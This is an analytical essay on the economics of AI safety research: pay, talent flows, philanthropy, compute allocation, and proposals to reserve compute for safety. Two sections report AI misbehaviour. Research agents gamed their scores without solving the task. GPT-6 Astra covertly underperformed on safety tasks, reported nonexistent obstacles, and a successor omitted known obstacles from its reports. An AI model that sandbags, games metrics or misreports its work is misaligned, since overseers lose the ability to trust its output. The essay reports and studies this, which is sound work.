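Companies devote a larger share of their papers to safety than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. When several institutions wrote a paper together, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors. Safety and reliability, a broad category that includes research on bias and privacy, made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

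*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tracked safety's share of published research over time, using an AI model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share seemed to rise at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. According to the paper, the fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more.

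Publications also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, six of them on safety, and publishes five of the safety projects but only 30 of the others. Safety then makes up 14 percent of its publications but 6 percent of its research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the sharpest drop at DeepMind. If they mostly held back capability research, safety's share of papers would rise even if no researcher changed subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may also keep safety results private because competitors could use them, which could instead lower safety's share of papers.

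### What employers pay

Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, about 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That comes to about $1.3 million a year for each employee, almost two thirds of it in shares. The rest, about $460,000, includes salary, benefits and payroll taxes. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that base salaries for the company's "staff" software engineers, a senior grade, range from $350,000 to $850,000.

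Companies bid for senior safety researchers too. OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job listed at $555,000 (*OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Universities and charities can rarely offer employees shares.

Philanthropists gave $110–130 million to AI safety in 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki that relays other people's estimates. The midpoint of that range would pay for about 93 employees for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee. Charities employ many more people with that money because their staff, like Stern's biologists, accept lower pay. But those staff give up more each time the companies raise their offers.

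Employers also make it hard to leave. Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses to keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025). Shares have a similar effect at Anthropic, because employees who leave early can lose their unvested shares. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese account of a CNN report, cites a Hill.com estimate that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million when the company went public in November 2026. The head of Hill.com said that very few people leave.

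### Researchers who change employers

Most moves reported in the press are between companies, and the researchers continue to work on safety. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, joined his team there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A few weeks later, a safety specialist left Anthropic for the $555,000 job at OpenAI. These moves raise pay and may weaken one company's safety team, but they don't change the total number of safety researchers.

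A researcher who moves from an independent group to a company also stays in the field and in McAleese's total, but her role changes. If an evaluator leaves METR for a safety team at Anthropic, she may get better access to models and more compute, but the public loses someone who could criticise Anthropic without risking her job.

Switches to capability research are harder to observe. A safety researcher who joins a training team in the same company often keeps the same job title, since many companies call nearly everyone a "member of technical staff". No published study appears to follow a group of safety researchers to see how many switch. Without one, the named cases can't show that switching is rare, but they do show that a researcher who wants to continue with safety work can usually find a company willing to pay for it.

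Some people leave without an obvious next job in the field. Mint reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His complaint was about values more than pay, so higher salaries would not fix it.

### AI professors who left universities

Universities began losing AI researchers to companies well before ChatGPT. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, traced AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from universities that lost professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money than students from other universities. The effect was significant for the loss of tenured professors, of professors at leading universities, and of specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's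 AI models.

Gofman and Jin tested whether another local change, such as a weaker city economy, could explain the result, and concluded that this was unlikely. They favor the explanation that students learned less about AI after their teachers left. Similarly, a safety professor who joins a company may do more research there, while her university trains fewer people who could have joined her. The comparison is imperfect because starting a company takes different skills from doing research, and because a professor's former students may follow her into industry.

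*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) as evidence that AI researchers are still moving to industry, and notes that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. Neither finding separates safety research from the rest of AI. The rapid growth in safety papers suggests that universities still attract students to the subject, even if they struggle to keep some of the faculty who teach it.

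### Compute outside the companies

Researchers outside the companies rent chips, share their university's, or apply for donated ones. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives academic projects time on public and donated computers. The pilot serves all kinds of AI research, so safety projects have to compete with other AI research for that time. Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million, and offers grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing credits.

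In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published *“The Main Resource is the Human”*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. More of them said they would spend a larger budget on people than on compute. But the survey predates the shortage of 2025–26 and covered AI researchers in general. Researchers who wanted to study very large models may also have stopped reporting a lack of compute because they had already joined a company or chosen questions that need fewer chips.

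Some research depends on data that more chips or higher salaries can't provide. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies hold records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. A university group studying whether a chatbot makes vulnerable users more dependent on it needs those records more than it needs extra GPUs. Strauss and colleagues also found that only 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

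### Money promised and money spent

The AI boom has also created donors who care about AI safety. The size of this effect, which Corden and Neary call the spending effect, depends on how much of the promised money reaches safety groups and when.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding for AI safety, 2024 | $110–130 million | Given |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Promised for health and "AI resilience" |
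| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $70 billion in shares | Shares set aside |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion in shares | Non-binding pledge for any cause |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, made its commitment in October 2025 and could keep it while spending most of the money on medical research. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest existing funder. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on a single round of grants for technical safety research.

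Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. The founders have far less than that in cash. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering. At the final price of $83, those sales would bring the seven a total of about $2 billion before tax. The prospectus also sets aside about 847 million shares for the public benefit fund, which at $83 each are worth the $70 billion shown in the table.

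Employees may give money sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff and other selected shareholders sell about $4.7 billion of shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their remaining shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. OpenAI's staff got permission to donate their shares in November 2025, 18 months later than expected, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Anthropic had offered to match employees' donations of shares, so a company's rules can speed up donations as well as delay them.

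Rich people often give more slowly than they promise. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites a finding that the wealth of the pledge's original American members rose by 283 percent in 15 years, although they had promised to give away at least half of it. Much of what they gave went to private foundations, which can hold it for years. Anthropic's staff may also have a financial reason to wait. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, many seem to think the company is worth more than its valuation, and someone who expects a share to double can expect to give twice as much by holding it.

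Donors may also prefer other causes. Charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare are hoping for the same money. If 1 percent of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $112 million a year, enough to roughly double philanthropic funding from its 2024 level. Ten percent would provide more than $1.1 billion a year.

Some donors' income rises with the price of compute. Observer reports that the Navigation Fund, the philanthropy of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and scientist Seemay Chou, gets part of its money from renting out GPUs for AI. When GPU rents rise, the fund can make larger grants, but its grantees get fewer GPUs for each dollar.

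Share prices create a similar timing problem. Safety groups can raise the most money when AI companies are worth the most, which is also when those companies pay researchers the most. If the boom ended, researchers would be cheaper to hire but donors would have less to give. A charity can protect itself by saving some of a large donation. It is less likely to have to return the money than groups were in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its bankruptcy led to demands for the return of grants. According to Transformer, donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face such claims even if the company failed.

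### People, money or compute

Anthropic has plenty of cash but too few chips, so compute probably limits its safety experiments more than money does. Its safety research probably used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026, around three times what philanthropists gave the whole AI safety field in 2024.

What independent groups lack depends on the kind of research they do. At September 2026 hourly prices, running eight H100s all year would cost about $230,000, half of what Anthropic spends on an average employee, excluding shares. A researcher who studies small models on those chips costs her employer more than the chips do. But a project using 1,000 B200s for a year would cost about $59 million, roughly half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. Groups that want to train their own large models are therefore short of both money and compute, while those that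 test finished models mainly need people.

Universities have a larger supply of potential researchers, since students want to work on safety. They mainly lack money for salaries and chips, so a large donation could help them fairly quickly, but they would still depend on a small number of experienced supervisors.

If even a modest part of the promised money arrived, a shortage of experienced people would limit the field as a whole more than a shortage of money. At $460,000 a person, $1.1 billion a year would pay for about 2,400 researchers, four times as many as McAleese counted in technical research. At the growth rate he gives, the field would take about seven years to reach that size. In the meantime, some of the new money would raise pay rather than add researchers, as Goolsbee found for federal research spending.

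*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) also concludes that access to technical talent is the bottleneck. It notes that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has supported only several hundred people since 2021, and it tests whether IT consulting firms could supply many more. Training newcomers is cheap compared with hiring experts. EA Crux Project puts the cost of a career change into AI safety at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme, and reports that 37 percent of participants in one 2022 course went on to work full time in the field. Funders can pay for many more training places, but they can't quickly produce people with years of experience on large models.

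The boom could make some of those people rich enough to leave. According to Tiền Phong, about 2,800 Anthropic employees hold shares worth more than $10 million. Someone that rich could join a small safety group on an ordinary salary, or start one and fund it. An independent group that hired one of them would gain the kind of experience that is hardest for it to afford. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial rewards would make it harder to keep employees committed to Anthropic's mission. Many employees will be free to sell or donate a large part of their shares for the first time in spring 2027, so few have yet had to decide whether to leave.

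## AI agents as a substitute for scarce safety researchers

AI agents could relieve the shortage of experienced safety researchers much sooner than training new people would. In principle, a company could run thousands of agents at once. But they run on the same kinds of chips as safety experiments, so relying on agents could replace a shortage of people with a shortage of compute. It is also unclear how much of the researchers' work agents can do well.

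### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in the Anthropic report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They tested whether AI agents could help. Jan Leike, one of the team, previously led OpenAI's Superalignment project, which planned to automate alignment research in much the same way.

The problem they gave the agents stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model acts as the teacher of a larger, stronger model. The student has to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, but the only labels it gets come from the teacher, which makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

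gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that gets 65 percent has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent within five days, using about 800 hours of agent time in total. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings.

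The agents and their experiments cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two Anthropic employees also cost about $18,000 a week on average, excluding shares, so the agents achieved much more for similar money. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because they worked several times as many hours as the researchers and could build on the researchers' code. The researchers might also have done better if they had spent their week inventing methods.

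The agents also needed help from human researchers, who built the tests and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with a lower score.

### What the score leaves out

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that the agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47 percent on coding problems, which was still twice the human result. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

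Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they drew out the model's own judgements too crudely, so another attempt might succeed.

They had chosen small models partly to keep each training run under two hours. Agents could test their ideas directly on large models, but this would take far more compute. If half of the $18,000 had paid for training runs, and each run had cost 100 times as much, the total would have been $909,000, almost all of it for chips.

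The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, we should expect this from anyone whose reward depends on an imperfect measure. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new data.

Most safety research has no reliable automatic score, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Wen and colleagues had the correct labels and could hide them from the agents, but nobody has labels that show whether a very capable model is concealing its aims, or which future danger most deserves attention. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do research that can be scored automatically and reliably, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do other safety research.

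Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good tests, which takes experienced people. They spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with those ideas themselves, so one researcher could supervise a lot of work. But they expect later ideas to be harder to check.

### Less work when the task is about safety

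Agents may also put less effort into a task because it concerns safety. In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was leaving safety work undone or reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project stalled for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested its models on pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

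| Runs that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose written reasoning stated a decision to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

OpenAI considers excessive caution the most likely cause of the gap and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Safety researchers often ask for things that sound dangerous, such as training a model to evade a monitor so that they can improve the monitor. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits this explanation. The last row of the table is weaker evidence for excessive caution, because the runs with ethical doubts may have differed in other ways.

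An overcautious model could still be open about what it has left undone. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the safety researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. An open refusal may delay a team by a few minutes, but a hidden one can lead the team to abandon a method that works.

It is hard to tell how much work OpenAI's safety teams lost. In everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capability requests. Astra may have withheld help much more often, since most of the gap in the coding test remained even when its reasoning contained no such explicit decision.

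A team that notices the problem can switch to another model if an equally able one is available. But newer models may need just as much checking. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

### Why cheap labour makes chips more valuable

Even perfectly reliable agents would need compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone therefore multiplies progress by 1.46 and makes an additional unit of compute 1.46 times as useful. The company then has more reason to take chips from customers, or from any research team that gains less from agents.

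The increase in labour is uncertain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic's staff as much as working four times as fast would. In a July 2026 note, METR guesses that overall research would go twice as fast once each researcher was about 3.5 times as productive, which is also what the formula gives.

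The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. The table below uses the same weights with different elasticities to show the effect of doubling labour while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress | Usefulness of another unit of compute | Progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 1.51 | × 1.23 | No limit |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | × 1.46 | × 1.46 | No limit |
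| 0.7 | × 1.43 | × 1.66 | × 6.4 |

The harder it is to replace compute with labour, the less agents achieve and the more valuable chips become. The elasticity of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses as a possible guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for labour and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model implies that labour and compute replace each other easily, while another, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models, implies that they hardly do. The data are patchy, so neither result is conclusive.

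Agents also use compute. If they did all the labour, then under Greenblatt's formula a team would do best to use 55 percent of its compute to run agents and 45 percent for experiments. Doubling its compute would let it run twice as many of both and double its progress, compared with a 37 percent rise if it had a fixed number of human researchers. In this extreme case, the shortage of people would become entirely a shortage of compute. Monitoring the agents would add about 20 percent to the compute they use, by OpenAI's estimate.

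Better software and chips reduce the compute that each agent needs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If AI labour and compute for experiments grew at those rates, an additional unit of experimental compute would become about 1.37 times as useful within a year. Reducing the compute that each agent needs would therefore increase competition for experimental compute.

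Unreliable agents also increase the demand for chips. If agents do all of a safety team's labour but complete only 10 of the 16 items they could have completed, the team's progress is 23 percent lower under the formula. The team would need 78 percent more experimental compute to make up the loss.

Evidence from inside Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that compute will soon hold research back. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion. But METR was studying progress in capabilities, where a company can avoid a bottleneck by moving compute from other work, which might include safety experiments.

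### Whether agents help safety or capability research more

Suppose safety gets 6 of a company's 100 units of research compute and capability research gets the other 94. Agents multiply the labour in each by different amounts, and managers move compute until the last unit is equally valuable in both. Greenblatt's formula then gives these results:

| Increase in safety labour | Increase in capability labour | Safety's compute | Safety's progress |
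|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 2 | 6.0 | × 1.46 |
| × 3 | × 2 | 8.7 | × 2.17 |
| × 2 | × 3 | 4.1 | × 1.23 |

In the last row, safety research loses almost a third of its compute but still makes 23 percent more progress, because it has twice as much labour. Capability research makes 85 percent more progress, so safety research could fall further behind what more capable models require.

In the table, managers are assumed to value each unit of progress equally, however much they already have. If they instead valued progress logarithmically, safety would keep its 6 units in every row.

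The second row is plausible if a lack of people has held back safety research more than capability research. Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of people limits alignment research today. Some safety work also needs little compute. If its exponents were 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, doubling labour would multiply progress by 1.74, compared with 1.46 under Greenblatt's weights. Anthropic's safety teams may already use agents relatively heavily. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety's share of compute in AI-driven research was 12 percent, twice its share of research compute overall.

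The last row is plausible if agents are mainly good at tasks with automatic scores. Developers can score much of capability research by whether code runs or a model does better on a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, not "messy" ones. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

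AI agents may quickly improve methods for supervising models or catching known kinds of misbehaviour, where researchers can score the results, but they may contribute much less to finding dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. If so, published results would grow fastest in the areas that were already easiest to measure.

People could make up some of the difference. Wen and colleagues want to give agents well-specified problems and spend their own time on vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. If agents took over half the work of a ten-person safety team, its members would have twice as much time for the other half, even if no agent could help with it. But the company could instead move five of the ten to capability research. The team would then complete as much work as before, with no extra time for the half that needs human judgement.

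## Reserving compute or money for safety

When AI agents help a company's safety team, the company can move the people and chips the team no longer needs to other work. Reserving a fixed share of compute, staff or budget for safety research would prevent this. It would also exempt safety from the equal-value rule, so the company would have to run some safety experiments that it values less than the work they displace. Reserving a share makes sense only if the public gains enough from those experiments to make up the difference.

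### The main proposals

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that more computing power, which often solves capability problems, would not by itself solve safety problems. A share of the budget suits that view because it can pay for researchers as well as chips. Their broad list of eligible work includes reducing bias, so a company could reach a third more easily than under a narrow definition of safety research.

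In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that US law require the leading AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The main aim is to slow capability research, and the safety minimum directs part of the freed compute to safety research. The full limits would start once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, but the group recommends a trial now with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a similar condition, under which companies would move compute and staff out of automated AI research only after that research passed a danger threshold.

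For a rough comparison using Anthropic's figures for 2026, one can apply the one-third share for safety proposed by Bengio and colleagues to the two thirds of compute that go to training, research and internal use.

| | Safety's share of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|
| Estimate for 2026 | 4% |
| AI Futures Project, trial | 5–20% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 22% |
| AI Futures Project, full minimum | 25% |

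A tax on chips would raise money for safety research without fixing how any company divides its compute. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, ends by asking whether governments should adopt one. He does not analyse the tax, but he does estimate how much a country should spend. If s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, the best level satisfies

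s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for the effect of spending, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level, 0.01 for the chance that AI kills everyone, and 180 for the number of years of consumption at which people value the rest of their lives. The product is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its income. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

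In an article by his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), Jones says AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma because each has a reason to race whatever the others do. A tax would at least apply to all of them. A 1 percent tax on $100 billion of chips would raise $1 billion, about eight times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. But safety researchers would pay the tax too, and some of the revenue would probably go into higher salaries.

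In *compute tax* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites Brian Albrecht's objection that taxing compute is an inefficient way to raise revenue, and agrees that this is true in normal times. Both were discussing support for people who lose their jobs to AI. The objection is weaker if heavy use of compute endangers other people, because a tax can then discourage harmful use. But a tax on every chip would discourage safety tests as much as risky training runs.

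### Customers or capability research

Any compute that safety gains has to come from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. The company in his model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, while its total compute doubles every six months. If the split stays the same, there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

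A regulator tries to lower that probability within two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan assumes that the value of customers' services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers alone pay, their share can therefore fall to

45 × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2 percent

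That leaves 14.8 percent for safety, nearly three times its original share. Safety researchers learn only 36 percent faster, because Gan again assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute.

From this point, the regulator can take one more percentage point of compute for safety from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research lengthens the 18 months by 0.11 months, or about three days. That delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level arrives, so the extra point removes 25 percent more risk than if it came from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips used in capability research, which become available when the research finishes because Gan assumes that the company no longer needs it after that.

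The loss from this second wait depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use at the end. Safety keeps 5 percent, so customers could have up to 95 percent. If the released chips are unsuitable for serving them, the customers' share stays at 45 percent.

| Customers' share afterwards | Risk removed per unit of service lost, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
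|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The regulator should take the next percentage point from customers if their later share is above 63.5 percent, and from capability research if it is below. At 63.5 percent, the two sources are equally good. This threshold changes a lot when Gan changes his assumptions.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
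| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly | 42.9% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers faster | 239.9% |
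| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |

A threshold above 95 percent means that capability research is the better source of compute however many chips customers could use later. The threshold gets this high when capability research is so large that losing a percentage point of compute hardly slows it, when safety researchers gain more from extra time than from extra chips, or when customers have so little compute left that losing another point hurts them badly. The threshold changes little with the length of the period, staying between about 60 and 64 percent for periods of 9 to 36 months.

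The value customers get from extra compute is the least certain of these inputs. Gan's baseline assumes that this value grows with the square root of compute, but he notes that short-run estimates of how buyers respond to token prices imply that it levels off much faster. Those estimates would strongly favour taking compute from capability research, though buyers may respond more over a longer period.

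### Why Anthropic's accounts point to capability research

Once capability research uses more than 64 percent of a company's compute, the company in every case gives up less by taking compute for safety from that research than from customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research, since its customers already get less compute than they want.

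His 73 percent includes free users and safety research. Capability research alone gets about 62 percent, just under the 64 percent mark. Taking compute from customers would then be cheaper only if customers could later use nearly all of Anthropic's chips. The conclusion probably still holds, but by a smaller margin than the 73 percent figure would give.

Gan adds that Anthropic gives up revenue for research partly because research keeps the company ahead of its rivals. A regulator would also weigh the danger that faster research creates for everyone else, so it would want less research than Anthropic does.

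### From 75 percent to 51 percent

Gan's regulator does better by changing safety's share over time. Under all the rules below except the first, customers lose 11.5 percent of services.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Safety keeps 5% of compute | 75.0% |
| Safety gets 14.8% throughout, from customers | 57.7% |
| Safety gets 25.8%, then 5%, from customers | 52.1% |
| Safety's share changes in twelve stages, from customers | 51.0% |
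| Twelve stages, with cuts to capability research allowed | 50.1% |

The last row assumes that customers cannot use the chips that capability research frees up. Under the best rule that takes compute only from customers, safety starts with more than a third of the total and is back at 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Safety gets more compute early because early safety knowledge reduces every later risk. Customers also lose less from a given share early on, when it amounts to fewer chips and each chip runs a weaker model.

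These probabilities follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed how uncertain it was. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. Assuming that safety research works this well leads to the result that more of it helps a lot. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, and the pause would cut it to 10 percent, the best customer-funded rule lowers it to 14 percent.

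In the baseline, Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months. If it continues, a constant safety share leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The 63.5 percent threshold is more robust, because it does not depend on the initial probability and rises only slightly if the danger continues.

### Checking how a company uses its chips

A reserved share needs a definition that outsiders can check, which OpenAI's failed 20 percent pledge lacked. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips. For each research job, the log would include the chip-hours, chip type, owner, code and data. For each customer request, it would include the account, model and number of tokens. Companies would convert all usage to one unit, such as H100-hours, and use AI systems and staff to classify research as capability work or other work.

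The company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked, and an outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. In Dean and Larsen's illustrations of a hypothetical company, capability work takes 66 percent of compute without limits and 20 percent with them, while customers' share rises to 51 percent.

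An auditor could detect a cut of that size much more easily than a breach of a small safety minimum. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the auditor could fail to notice if Anthropic stopped all its safety research.

Companies could also meet a minimum by relabelling dual-purpose work as safety research without changing the research. Dean and Larsen's narrow definition of safety work closes this loophole, but they warn that companies may still misclassify projects without intending to deceive. A company might also move capability work to outside suppliers whose chips do not appear in its logs.

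The AI Futures Project would avoid having to classify most of the work by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved compute. A company that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals how a model is built. But researchers may leave the company's newest methods out of their experiments to keep them secret, which would make the results less relevant to its newest models. The group therefore suggests starting by reserving 5 percent of compute, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capability research.

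Gan's results also suggest that dual-purpose work is harder for a regulator to handle. He tested constant shares that a regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capabilities, not knowing this raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the baseline budget. When it might, the increase reached as much as 5.9 points if customers could use all the released chips. He considered only 13 possible cases, so the comparison is suggestive.

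Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that rules for counting compute should not discourage companies from reducing risks. A limit on research compute would discourage safety testing if the tests counted towards it.

Companies do not yet keep accounts of this kind. Anthropic plans its compute as one pool, and its 6 percent figure for safety relied on best-effort labels. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring their models and having independent auditors assess the controls. As Gan points out, the accord does not require them to devote any particular amount of compute to safety.

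### What the Human Genome Project's share bought

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, reserved part of its budget for studying its ethical, legal and social effects. James Watson, its first director at the US National Institutes of Health, announced the plan in 1988. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, and Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum in 1993.

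The funding has lasted, growing from $1.57 million a year in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), a document from NHGRI, the genome institute that runs the programme. But the share has risen little above the legal minimum. Watson had suggested that it could reach 10 percent by 1996, yet between 2018 and 2021 it never exceeded 5.4 percent.

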